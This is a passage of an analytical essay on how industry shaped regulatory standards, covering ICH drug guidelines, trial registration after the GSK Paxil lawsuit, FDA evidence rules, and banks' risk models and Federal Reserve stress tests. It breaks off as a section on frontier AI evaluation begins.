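In April 1990, three regulators and three drug-industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan founded the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Companies that wanted to sell a drug in all three markets had to satisfy three sets of technical requirements, and ICH set out to write common ones. By 2021 it had issued nearly 70 guidelines, on subjects from animal tests to factory standards.

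ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021) sets out five steps:

1. A working group of experts from the regulators and the industry writes a draft.
2. All members, including the industry associations, try to agree on the technical content. The regulators then adopt the draft for consultation.
3. Each regulator collects comments in its own country or region, and the working group revises the text.
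4. The regulators adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect at home.

ICH first issued its guideline on good clinical practice in 1996. The guideline sets out the duties of everyone involved in a trial on human subjects, including the sponsor (usually the company that pays for the trial), the doctors who run it and the ethics board that reviews it. ICH revised it in 2016, and in June 2019 its members approved a second, larger revision, according to Plesner's *New version of ICH GCP Guideline E6(R3) on Good Clinical Practice*. Regulators from several countries drafted this revision together with industry representatives, according to Sidley Austin's *International Council Finalizes Modernized Global Good Clinical Practice Guideline* (2025). FDA put the draft out for comment in May 2023, and ICH adopted the final text on 6 January 2025.

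Under the 2025 version of the guideline, sponsors should put most of their checking where mistakes could hurt participants or spoil the results. This saves companies money, but academic researchers wanted it too. In 2016 more than a hundred of them complained to ICH that the existing guideline made simple, low-risk trials needlessly expensive, so it is hard to credit the change to the industry's seat at ICH.

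The guideline's legal force depends on where it is adopted. Kim and Livornese (2025), in *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline*, report that the European Medicines Agency set 23 July 2025 as the date for the new text to take effect. Under EU clinical trials law, sponsors must take account of ICH's guideline. In the United States, FDA issued it in September 2025 as guidance, which does not bind companies, according to Sidley Austin's *US FDA's Adoption of ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (2025). Companies' legal duties, such as obtaining patients' consent, come from FDA's own regulations, some of them older than ICH. Companies mostly follow the guidance anyway, because FDA can refuse to rely on data from a badly run trial. If only binding rules count, the industry's influence through this guideline is therefore weaker in the United States than in Europe, even though the text is the same.

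### The argument over the industry's seat

ICH credits its guidelines with preventing duplicate trials, reducing animal tests and bringing medicines to patients sooner. Since 2000 companies have also had a common format for their applications. These benefits are plausible, since repeating a study for another regulator wastes time and exposes more people or animals to an experiment. But the list comes from ICH itself, and savings for companies alone do not show that the common standard is high enough.

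The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued in 2002 that ICH had loosened some safety tests to speed up drug development. One of the clearest examples is the length of long-term toxicity studies in dogs and other non-rodents. FDA had generally wanted 12 months of dosing, while European regulators accepted six. In 1998 ICH settled on nine months. Europe went on accepting six, so the main change was a shorter test for the American market. ICH's experts had reviewed past drugs and thought the extra months seldom revealed anything important, and FDA kept the option of asking for longer studies. Both sides could be right about the facts, because they disagree about how much risk of missing a rare harm is acceptable to save three months of testing and some animals.

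Critics also objected to who took part. The founding industry associations represented companies that develop new drugs. Makers of generic drugs became members only in June 2016, after 20 years as an "interested party", according to their international association (IGBA 2016). Patients and academic researchers had no seat of their own, and in 2021 ICH's management committee said it was still exploring closer work with them.

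Lindström-Gommers (2016), chair of ICH's Assembly, explained in *ICH Reform* how the 2015 reform answered some of these criticisms. ICH became a non-profit association under Swiss law, with an Assembly of all its members, and planned to replace its previous industry funding with fees from every member. Industry members can vote on some matters but not on the adoption of final guidelines. Regulators had already been given the final say in 2012, so on this point the reform mostly made an earlier change permanent.

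The industry kept much of its role. Its three founding associations have permanent seats on the management committee, which recommends new topics and oversees the working groups. Their experts still help write the first draft, and the members still try to reach consensus on it before public consultation.

The reform also made the guidelines apply more widely. Before joining, a regulator must have implemented three of them, including the one on good clinical practice, and ICH expects it to adopt the rest. Tellner (2015), a director of the European drug industry's association, called the new body "a game changer" for the industry in *ICH opens up for the world*, because emerging markets would now apply the same guidelines. Membership grew from 8 in 2015 to 25 in November 2025, according to RQA's *ICH Assembly Meeting Singapore November 2025* (2025). The companies gave up a vote on the final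 text, but the text they help draft now reaches many more countries.

### Trial registers: what companies offered and what others forced

A company that runs ten trials and publishes only the three that went well can make a useless drug look good. A public register helps prevent this by listing trials before anyone knows the outcome, and it can also hold the results. Glaxo Wellcome promised such a register in 1998. Nothing obliged GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), formed when the company later merged, to keep that promise, and according to the British trials researcher Iain Chalmers, the register did not last after the merger.

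On 2 June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud. He alleged that it had concealed trials in which its antidepressant Paxil worked no better than a placebo in children and adolescents, and in some cases might have made suicidal thoughts more likely. It was the first lawsuit to argue that suppressing negative results was illegal, according to KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials*. The Canadian medical journal CMAJ reported that the evidence included a leaked company memo.

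According to American Medical News' *News in Brief* (2004), GSK posted the full results of all its Paxil trials in young people on 10 June and announced an online register covering all its medicines on 18 June. In August it settled the lawsuit, calling the accusations "unfounded" and saying it wanted to avoid the cost of defending itself. The law firm Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005) correctly stresses that GSK had developed the register before the settlement, but the company announced it 16 days after Spitzer sued.

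The settlement turned a plan that GSK could have dropped into an obligation with deadlines. GSK paid $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of every trial completed after 27 December 2000. It also had to post summaries of older trials likely to matter to doctors, as Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure* reports. The deal was to last ten years. It went beyond what the US drug makers' association was prepared to support, according to Pink Sheet's *Paxil Settlement Requires Disclosure Of Early Phase Research*. The association opened a database of results for marketed drugs in October 2004, and other large companies announced registers of their own.

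In September 2004 the members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, who edit several of the world's leading journals, said they would publish a new trial only if its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The policy applied to trials that began enrolling from July 2005. This put pressure on companies, which need these journals because doctors rely on them when deciding what to prescribe.

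The editors required a register that was free to search, open to any sponsor and run by a non-profit body, which ruled out companies' own registers. At the time only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified. Congress had ordered the creation of this US government site in 1997 for trials of drugs for serious diseases. The site's director, Deborah Zarin, and colleagues reported that the number of trials on it rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005. At first, some companies registered trials but left out the name of the drug or the outcome they planned to measure.

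In September 2007, Congress passed a law requiring that most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest phase be registered and their results reported.

| | Company and trade registers | GSK settlement | Journal editors | Law of 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Companies that choose to | GSK | Anyone who wants to publish in these journals | Sponsors of most later-phase trials under US rules |
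| Where | Company or trade association site | GSK's site | Independent public register | ClinicalTrials.gov |
| When to list a trial | Varied | Mainly concerned results | Before the first patient enrols | Within 21 days of the first patient |
| Results | Mostly for marketed drugs | Summaries of all trials since late 2000 | Not required | Usually within a year of the trial's main completion date |
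| Penalty | None | Court enforcement | No publication | Fines of up to $10,000 a day |

Congress took little from the companies' registers. It kept the government's site, and its requirement for early registration resembles the editors' condition. The requirement to report results is closer to what GSK had agreed to, but legislators had introduced a bill for a public results database in October 2004, before most companies' registers had been tried.

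GSK's register did influence the debate, though not in a way the company wanted. In May 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski used unpublished trials from the register to show that GSK's diabetes drug Avandia was associated with more heart attacks. The finding reached Congress while it was working on the law and gave legislators a recent example of what doctors might miss when results stay unpublished.

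Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that only 41 percent of the trials legally due to report results by then had done so on time, and that companies were more likely to report on time than academic sponsors. Habits formed under the settlement and the industry's own registers may have helped companies comply, and so may their large legal departments.

### The agency that decided what counts as evidence

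FDA had much more control over the basic test that a new drug must pass. In 1937 more than a hundred Americans, many of them children, died after taking a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous solvent. The company had not tested it for safety, and no law required it to. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies send FDA evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. If FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could normally start selling it.

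Congress did not specify the tests. *Reputation and Power* (2010), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, describes how FDA's own doctors and pharmacologists developed them. They came to consider effectiveness along with safety, since a dangerous drug may be worth taking for a fatal disease but not for a headache. By the late 1950s, effectiveness was a factor in some FDA decisions, although the law mentioned only safety.

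Thalidomide made this approach famous. In September 1960, the American company Merrell applied to sell the sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer in charge, repeatedly found the evidence inadequate, and each time the company had to apply again. By the time Merrell withdrew the application in 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress passed a stronger drug law that October.

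The 1962 law required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". It also ended automatic approval, so companies had to wait for FDA's approval. FDA's regulations of 1963 divided human testing into three phases: small safety studies, early studies in patients, and larger trials of whether the drug works. In 1970 FDA defined a well-controlled study in detail, including a proper comparison group and steps to reduce bias. The manufacturers' association challenged the regulations in court and lost.

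The 1962 standard codified the regulator's practice rather than a company's. There was little industry practice to copy, because many companies had supported their claims with testimonials from doctors who had tried the drug, and the controlled trial had come largely from academic and publicly funded researchers. When FDA applied the new standard to more than 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market since 1938, it found over 1,000 of them ineffective for their claimed uses. A rule based on what companies were already doing would have left many of those products on the market.

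Carpenter attributes FDA's success to its reputation among several groups. Doctors and scientists respected its expertise, and after thalidomide the public and Congress saw it as a protector. Companies needed its approval for each new drug, so they had reason to stay on good terms with it. As a result, FDA could not only approve or refuse drugs but also define the terms in which companies, doctors and foreign regulators thought about evidence. The three phases became the normal way to develop a drug even where US law did not apply.

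FDA's legal position must also have mattered. The car safety agency lost cases in the 1970s because it had to prove that new technology would work on real roads. A drug company, by contrast, had to prove its case to FDA before it could sell a drug. FDA's reputation may explain how boldly it used this power, but an equally respected agency without the power would have had a harder time.

The industry had some part in the 1962 law. Its lawyers and friendly senators helped weaken the bill that June, before the thalidomide story broke. The phrase "substantial evidence" set a milder test than some reformers wanted. The FDA gained its greatest influence afterwards, when it decided what the phrase meant.

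An agency that guards its reputation can also be too cautious, because the public notices the victims of a bad drug more readily than patients who died waiting for a good one. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, with little gain in effectiveness. Others thought the decline had begun before the law and had partly scientific causes. Pressure from AIDS patients in the 1980s led FDA to speed up access to some drugs. Since 1992 companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviewing their applications, and every five years they negotiate with FDA over its performance goals. This gives the industry a say in how fast the agency works, though the law still requires evidence that a drug is effective.

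### What a permanent seat adds to an early start

An early adopter offers a regulator something that already works, which is most valuable when officials need an answer quickly, as the FDA did in October 1982. The firm loses much of this advantage once the rule exists, because officials have their own experience of the rule, competitors have caught up, and the next accident may require something the firm never tried.

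A seat on a standards body stays useful because standards need revision. The drug industry's associations helped write the good clinical practice guideline in 1996 and could send experts back for both later versions, regardless of what their members had done in between. They can also argue against a change before a draft is published. ISPE's *ICH Quality Guidelines* explains that companies outside ICH mainly get to comment at the consultation stage, after the working group has agreed on a draft. Since the management committee recommends new topics, a seat there may also affect which problems get a guideline.

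This kind of influence is harder to trace than an early adopter's. FDA stated what it had taken from the packaging committee, but an ICH draft is published as the joint work of regulators and companies, so an outsider often cannot tell who proposed a sentence or had one removed. In 2013 ICH began publishing more of its agendas and work plans, which show what the groups are discussing but not who won each argument.

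A seat on the committee that writes a guideline does not guarantee that regulators will apply it. European companies objected strongly when a draft guideline on changes to approved drugs would have let regulators adopt only parts of it, according to Citeline's *EU Pharma Slams ICH Proposal For Selective Adoption Of Quality Guideline*. A seat also gives companies no control over people outside the committee. By 2004 the industry had been writing guidelines with regulators for 14 years, but Spitzer and the journal editors could make companies disclose their trials without its agreement.

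## Banks' own risk models and the supervisors' stress tests

Drug companies helped write the standards for testing medicines, but the FDA still judged the results. Large banks won a more unusual concession in the 1990s, when regulators let them use their own models to calculate their legally required capital. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs a bank's losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Banks usually want to hold less of it than regulators do, because borrowing is cheaper. After the 2008 financial crisis, US supervisors began running their own tests of the largest banks, and the banks have since fought to find out how those tests work.

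### Value at risk and stress tests

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99 percent level is $1 million, it should lose more than $1 million on about one trading day in 100. A stress test calculates what the portfolio would lose in a specified bad scenario, such as a crash in share prices.

Suppose a bank holds $10 million of shares and $10 million of long-term government bonds. Over the past year, the standard deviation of daily price changes (roughly, the size of a typical move) was 1 percent for the shares and 0.5 percent for the bonds, and the two moved independently. In the stress scenario, shares fall by 30 percent and bonds by 10 percent.

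| | Shares | Bonds | Whole portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical daily move | $100,000 | $50,000 | $112,000 |
| One-day VaR at 99% | $233,000 | $116,000 | $260,000 |
| Loss in the stress scenario | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million |

The typical move for the whole portfolio is the square root of 100,000² + 50,000². The bank multiplies this by 2.33 because, on a bell curve, one outcome in 100 is more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. The resulting VaR is smaller than the sum of the two separate VaRs because shares and bonds rarely have their worst days at the same time.

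These estimates depend on the past year being a good guide to the future. If shares and bonds began to fall together, VaR would rise to about $350,000. After a year in which prices moved half as much, the bank would report only $130,000 for the same holdings. VaR also doesn't show how large the loss could be on the worst day in a hundred. A stress test estimates large losses directly, but somebody has to choose the scenario, and the test doesn't show how likely it is.

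### What the industry did between 1993 and 1995

In July 1993 the Group of Thirty, a private body of senior bankers, officials and economists, published a report on derivatives from a study led by Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of J.P. Morgan. The report made 20 recommendations to dealers and users of derivatives and only four to governments. It recommended that dealers measure their market risk every day, preferably as value at risk (VaR), regularly simulate stressed markets, and keep the staff who measured risk independent of the traders. The trade press read the report as a case against new law, as in FX Markets' *Group Of Thirty Derivatives Report Urges Self-Regulation By Market*.

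J.P. Morgan already worked this way, since Weatherstone wanted a one-page summary of the whole bank's risk every afternoon. In October 1994 the bank released its method, RiskMetrics, for free, along with regularly updated data on how much market prices moved and how closely they moved together. Smaller firms could now calculate VaR without collecting the data themselves. J.P. Morgan lost little by giving the method away, because it earned its money from trading and advice. It also stood to benefit if clients and regulators adopted a measure that it understood better than others did.

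Meanwhile, derivatives were causing scandals. Orange County in California went bankrupt in December 1994 after losing about $1.6 billion on interest-rate bets, and in February 1995 one trader's losses destroyed the British bank Barings. The following month, six securities firms made their agreement to head off a derivatives law. The Los Angeles Times (1995) named them as Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, CS First Boston, Merrill Lynch, Salomon Brothers and Lehman Brothers. It put their share of the derivatives business at more than 90 percent, which can only be right for securities firms' part of the business, since commercial banks were the largest dealers.

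The six promised to file voluntary reports with the two federal agencies that oversee securities and futures. They would estimate the two-week loss that their portfolios should exceed only 1 percent of the time, and have outside auditors check their models. The Securities and Exchange Commission had helped draft the plan, so it was partly negotiated, like the carmakers' braking pledge.

Congress did not pass a derivatives law. One bill, H.R. 20, would have created a legal framework and required the agencies to coordinate. Its sponsor later told a House hearing that industry and regulators had carried out its main provisions on their own and that the markets were stronger as a result. Since even the bill's sponsor said this, voluntary action probably helped forestall legislation. But the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, also opposed legislation, and the party that had just taken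 control of Congress generally wanted less regulation, so the bill might have failed anyway.

Efforts to forestall derivatives regulation worked for about 15 years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, the market in privately negotiated derivatives had grown in the 1980s without any agency overseeing it comprehensively. The 2000 act confirmed that most of these contracts between large institutions would stay outside the agencies' authority, even though a heavily indebted hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, had nearly collapsed two years earlier. In 2008 the insurer AIG needed a government rescue, largely because of derivatives it had sold. In 2010 Congress required dealers to report their trades and to put many of them through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller.

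### The Basel amendment of 1996

The industry had a more direct effect on capital rules. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors from the main financial countries agree on common standards, set the first international capital rule in 1988. Banks had to hold capital of 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets, a total that includes safer assets at less than their full value. The rule hardly dealt with losses from trading. In April 1993 the Committee proposed to fill this gap with its own formula, the same for every bank.

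Banks replied that the formula was cruder than the models they already used and would give them no reason to improve those models. The Committee tested the idea of relying on banks' own models by asking 15 banks to calculate VaR for the same portfolio of about 350 positions. In April 1995 it published a new proposal to let banks use their own models, and it adopted the final amendment in January 1996.

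The draft published before the banks argued for internal models did not include them, which is unusually good evidence of what regulators would have done without the early adopters. The Committee also recorded that it changed its approach after hearing from the industry. The change cannot be credited to any single firm, because several large banks used VaR and RiskMetrics was only one version of it.

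The Committee adopted the idea but tightened the settings. RiskMetrics used a 95 percent confidence level and a one-day horizon. The amendment required 99 percent and ten days, though a bank could multiply a one-day figure by the square root of ten. RiskMetrics also gave most weight to the last few weeks of prices, so its data had a weighted average age of about three weeks. The amendment required at least a year of data with an average age of six months or more, which ruled out J.P. Morgan's published weighting.

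Capital then had to equal the previous day's VaR or a multiple of the average VaR over the past 60 days, whichever was higher. The multiplier was at least 3 and rose if the bank's losses exceeded its one-day VaR too often in 250 trading days.

| Days on which the loss exceeded VaR | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 3.40 |
| 6 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | 4.00 |

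An accurate model should produce two or three such days a year. It would still produce five or more by chance in about 11 percent of years, so supervisors had some discretion over the middle rows. Supervisors also had to approve each model, and the bank had to run stress tests, use the model in its daily business and keep its risk staff independent of its traders.

For the portfolio of shares and bonds, the ten-day VaR is about $820,000, and the bank needs three times that, about $2.5 million, in capital. Banks complained that tripling their estimates was arbitrary and took away much of the benefit of having a good model. Yet $2.5 million is well below the $4 million that the bank would lose in the stress scenario, and after a calm year the bank would need only half as much capital.

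### From trading to lending

Banks next wanted to use models for loans, the largest source of risk for most of them. J.P. Morgan published CreditMetrics, a counterpart to RiskMetrics, in 1997. The Committee was more cautious this time, and concluded in 1999 that banks had too little data on defaults, and too few ways of checking their models, to use full credit models to set capital requirements. Credit models are harder to check than VaR, which can be compared with a new result every trading day, because a loan may take years to go bad.

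Basel II, the revised accord of 2004, was a compromise in which the Committee wrote the formula and banks that got approval supplied inputs. Under the basic version, a bank estimated only the probability that each borrower would default within a year. Under the advanced version, it also estimated how much the borrower would owe at default and how much the bank would lose.

The next table shows the capital the formula required for a $100 corporate loan, assuming the bank would lose 45 percent of the debt in a default and the loan had two and a half years left. The 1988 rule required $8 for every such loan.

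| Bank's estimate of the yearly chance of default | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | $3.96 |
| 0.5% | $5.57 |
| 1% | $7.39 |
| 2% | $9.19 |

A bank that lowered its estimate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent therefore cut its required capital by a quarter. Because defaults were so rare, its supervisor might need years to find out whether the lower figure was wrong.

### Did banks report their risks honestly?

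German banks began moving their loans to the model-based approach in 2007, one portfolio at a time. This allowed Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, to compare loans already under the approach with loans still waiting for approval. Banks reported lower default probabilities for the first group, but those loans defaulted more often. In the working-paper version, published in 2016, actual default rates exceeded the estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. For a loan with a reported default probability of 1 percent, an error that size means the true risk was 1.5 to 2 times the reported figure.

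The crisis affected both groups of loans, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, though it could have made any honest forecast look too low. Inexperience with the new models is a better excuse, but the people setting prices seem to have known about the risk, because the banks charged *higher* interest on the loans they had reported as safer. Banks that stood to gain more from low estimates also underreported more.

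*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Matthew Plosser and João Santos, 2018) compares the risk estimates that US banks reported for loans they had made together. Each bank reports its own estimate for the same borrower, so any difference must come from the banks. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, particularly on large and opaque loans, and their estimates matched the loans' interest rates less well. An earlier version of the paper found that average default probabilities could differ between banks by up to one percentage point, enough to raise the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by up to a third.

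The evidence on trading models is more mixed. Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien found in 2002 that six large US banks had, if anything, set their VaR too high during fairly quiet markets, and so had lost more than VaR on fewer days than expected. In 2007, however, the Swiss bank UBS lost more than its VaR on 29 days. The Basel Committee reported in 2013 that when 15 banks calculated capital for the same diversified portfolio, their results ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Some of that gap arose because supervisors had set different multipliers, so banks choosing convenient models can't explain all of it.

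### The supervisors run their own test

By late 2008 investors no longer believed what large banks said about their mortgage losses. Michael Barr, who was then at the US Treasury and later joined the Federal Reserve's Board, describes the response in a speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Early in 2009 the Treasury and the bank regulators designed a test for the 19 largest institutions:

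1. They wrote a scenario with a deeper and longer recession than forecasters expected, including a further steep fall in house prices.
2. They worked out a range of loss rates for each type of loan, and questioned the banks about their own data and assumptions.
3. They calculated how much capital each bank would need to survive and keep lending.
4. They published the results bank by bank.

Ten of the 19 banks had to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine raised their share from private investors within the six-month deadline, and the cost of insuring against a large bank's default fell to its level before the worst of the crisis. Barr thinks well of the exercise, as might be expected of someone who helped run it, but he admits that the government's financial backing of the banks played a big part. Without it, a harsh result could have started a panic.

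The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to run such tests every year. In 2009 the Fed had used the banks' own estimates as a starting point, but under the new system it projected most losses with its own models, using detailed data from each bank. The Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes 21 of these models, which together project a bank's capital over nine quarters. One of the Fed's stated principles is that its projections should be independent of the banks' own.

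From 2011 the Fed could also stop a bank from paying dividends or buying back shares if it failed the test or if its planning was poor. Banks disliked the second ground, which they thought subjective, and complained that they had to hold extra capital to be sure of passing. In 2020 the Fed gave up the right to object to a bank's planning and turned the test result into a capital requirement, the stress capital buffer:

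buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + one year of planned dividends

A bank that starts at 12 percent, falls to 9.5 percent in the scenario and plans dividends worth 0.5 percent must hold a buffer of 3 percent on top of the basic minimum of 4.5 percent. The buffer cannot be less than 2.5 percent, and the very largest banks have a further surcharge.

### What remained of the banks' approach

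Regulators initially kept VaR after the crisis. In 2009 the Basel Committee made banks add a second VaR, calculated from a period of severe losses, so that a calm year could no longer halve the capital requirement. It later decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5 percent of days, which, unlike VaR, reflects how large the losses on those days are. Banks may still calculate it with their own models, but only for trading desks that pass checks.

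In December 2017 the Committee agreed to further restrict banks' use of their own models. Banks could no longer use the advanced version for loans to large companies or other banks, or any internal model for operational risk, meaning losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. The Committee also set a floor, which requires a bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 percent of what the standard formulas would give, whatever its models produce. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the formulas and $55 billion under its models has to use $72.5 billion. The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025 and plans to finish in 2030.

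US law is stricter, since Dodd-Frank does not let banks use models to go below the standard requirement. In 2023 the US agencies proposed ending the use of internal models for loans, but banks fiercely opposed the plan and the agencies did not adopt it. The agencies proposed new capital rules in March 2026. Barr voted against them, arguing in his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026) that they would lower banks' common equity when combined with the planned changes to the stress test. The Federal Reserve's (2026) voting record shows no final version by the end of October.

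The banks had a lasting influence on the method regulators use, but they kept little control over it. Regulators took VaR from them, as the drafts of 1993 and 1995 document, and risk models remain part of the rules thirty years later. But after the first disaster, regulators stopped accepting a bank's own figure without a second calculation to limit it. Stress testing followed the same pattern. The Group of Thirty had recommended that dealers run their own stress tests, and the largest US banks still have to do so, but the Fed's test sets their capital buffer.

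### The lawsuit and the plan to publish the models

Before 2025, the Fed published the scenario each February and a general description of its models, but not the full equations. Banks therefore couldn't predict their buffers, which sometimes changed a lot from year to year. Hintze (2026) notes that the biggest banks had long wanted more disclosure, and that Randal Quarles, who led the Fed's bank supervision from 2017 to 2021, had argued for it too.

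In December 2024 bank trade associations sued the Fed. They argued that if a test determines a legal requirement, the public must be allowed to comment on its models and scenarios, as with any other rule. The Fed had announced the day before the lawsuit that it would seek comment on both. Barr says it did so in anticipation of the lawsuit as well as in response to it. Michelle Bowman, who now leads supervision, supported the change but regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as quoted in *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

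In April 2025 the Fed proposed to base each buffer on the average of two years' results. If a bank's result rose from 3 percent to 4, its buffer would rise to 3.5 percent in the first year. In October the Fed published the equations, variables and coefficients of all its models and proposed to make such disclosure permanent. The public could also comment each year on the next scenario and on any material change to a model. A change would count as material if it moved any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025).

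The banks asked for more in a joint letter from SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's association, and other trade groups. They wanted the Fed to seek comment on every model change, however small, and to write its promises of openness into the regulation itself, where a later Board would find them harder to drop.

### The argument for disclosure

The strongest argument for showing banks how the Fed sets their capital buffers is fairness. Raising the buffer by one percentage point ties up $10 billion at a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, and the Fed can make mistakes. In 2024 it reduced Goldman Sachs's buffer from 6.4 to 6.2 percent after the bank appealed.

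The Fed lists other benefits in its proposal. Academics and analysts could find weaknesses in the models, and investors could judge a bank's risks better. Banks that knew how much capital a new line of business would require could plan further ahead and might lend more. The Fed also suggests that publishing the models would reassure people that officials had not adjusted the results to please or punish banks. These benefits are plausible, but most depend on outsiders studying 21 models, and the banks have by far the most reason to do that.

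### The objection that banks will tune their portfolios

Barr compares full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". Suppose the Fed's model predicts that two kinds of loan would each lose 5 percent in a recession. A bank's own staff agree about the first kind but expect the second, which pays more interest, to lose 8 percent. If the bank moves $1 billion from the first kind to the second, its tested loss on that money stays at $50 million, and its buffer doesn't change. If its staff are right, its real loss on that money in a recession would rise to $80 million.

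Some banks did something like this in the late 2010s, when they bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession resembling the Fed's scenario. These "macro hedges" were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep renewing them at soaring prices. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice. This supports Barr's point about incentives, but it also shows that partial secrecy did not prevent gaming.

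Barr's (2025) *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* of the tests gives ten objections, several of them about what happens to the models over time. Barr expects banks to complain about the parts of a model that overstate their losses and keep quiet about the parts that understate them, so each round of comments is likely to lower capital. This would loosen the standard, unlike Puller's ratchet, which tightened it when a firm showed what it could do. Barr also warns that banks might stop investing in their own models and crowd into assets that the Fed's models treat leniently. The Fed lists this "model monoculture" among the drawbacks of its plan, along with models that adapt more slowly.

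A regulator has been slow to update its model before. Before 2008, a federal regulator tested the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with a model it had written into a public rule. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in 2015 that the regulator had never re-estimated the model, even as mortgages became much riskier. Both companies passed their tests until shortly before the government had to take them over. The Fed's new process is more flexible because the Fed can still change its models every year, but it must first publish any material change and answer the comments.

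Barr also thinks the loosening began before anyone had commented. By his account, the new models for loans, trading and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed expected changes in its model of banks' income to offset most of this increase. Barr doubts the offset will last, because the income model would rely partly on the industry's own estimates.

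The treatment of trading losses has a similar history. The Fed proposed to use the Basel Committee's figures as the basis for its assumptions about how long banks would need to sell their holdings. The Fed says the Committee set those figures in consultation with the financial industry. Barr complains that the new periods are shorter, which makes the losses smaller. The banks' views can therefore reach the Fed's test through an international standard, even if the banks don't comment on the test itself.

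The Fed proposed to choose the date on which it tests trading portfolios from a whole year instead of five months, to make it harder for banks to game the test by adjusting their holdings just beforehand. That should help with trading portfolios, but it does nothing about loans, which banks choose to make over years and hold for longer.

Barr proposes instead that the Fed stop using the test to set capital requirements. A fixed buffer would replace the present one, with a higher requirement for banks that trade heavily. He argues that the Fed would then have no legal reason to publish its models and could change the scenarios freely, because the test would no longer determine a legal duty. He accepts that capital requirements would match each bank's risks less closely. I find this proposal the more convincing one, because a test that sets a legal requirement has to be predictable, and banks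 can prepare for a predictable test, which makes it worse at finding hidden weaknesses. But the proposal would work only if the fixed buffers were high enough, and banks would lobby over those too.

### The rules of September 2026

In February 2026 the Fed decided to leave buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could calculate them with models that took account of public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr dissented, saying that this was the stagnation he had predicted (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026). A one-year delay during a change of system is weak evidence of a permanent slowdown, but it meant that the 2026 test did not affect how much capital banks had to hold.

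The banks did well in the test. The Federal Reserve's (2026) June announcement put their total projected losses at more than $708 billion, with capital falling by 1.6 percentage points. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this was the smallest decline since the 2020 reform. According to the Federal Reserve's (2026) description of its methods, the test mostly used the previous year's models, so the new models can't explain the small decline. A milder scenario may be part of the reason, since Barr had described the draft scenario as less severe than most earlier ones.

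The Board adopted the final rules on 29 September by six votes to one, with Barr against, and the Federal Reserve (2026) announced them the next day. The rules largely follow the proposals, according to Bao's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The public will be able to comment each year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sets of market shocks, and the Fed will count whichever causes the greater loss. The Fed will start averaging results over two years in 2028, so that every result in the average comes from a model that has been open to comment. It expects buffers to vary about half as much from year to year, without materially changing the overall level of capital.

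The trade associations welcomed the rules. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reports that two provisions came from public comments. The Fed also opened a new consultation on the part of its income model that Barr had criticised. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, called the test an increasingly hollow exercise and, like Barr, thinks it should no longer set banks' capital requirements.

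The banks won these changes because they sued and because the Fed's leadership already agreed with them. Early compliance contributed little, although three decades of building risk models must have helped the banks argue about the details. The new rules have not yet been through a recession or a change in the Fed's leadership. A later Board could drop the averaging or write harsher scenarios. But as Barr pointed out when he voted against publishing the models, the banks would still know the equations, so the Board would have to replace the models to restore any secrecy.

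## Frontier AI evaluation and the first laws that draw on it

Bank supervisors ended up running their own stress tests, but governments still learn much of what they know about the dangers of advanced AI from the companies that build it. Those companies began testing their models for dangerous abilities before any law required it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since turned parts of that practice into legal duties.

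### What developers adopted before they had to

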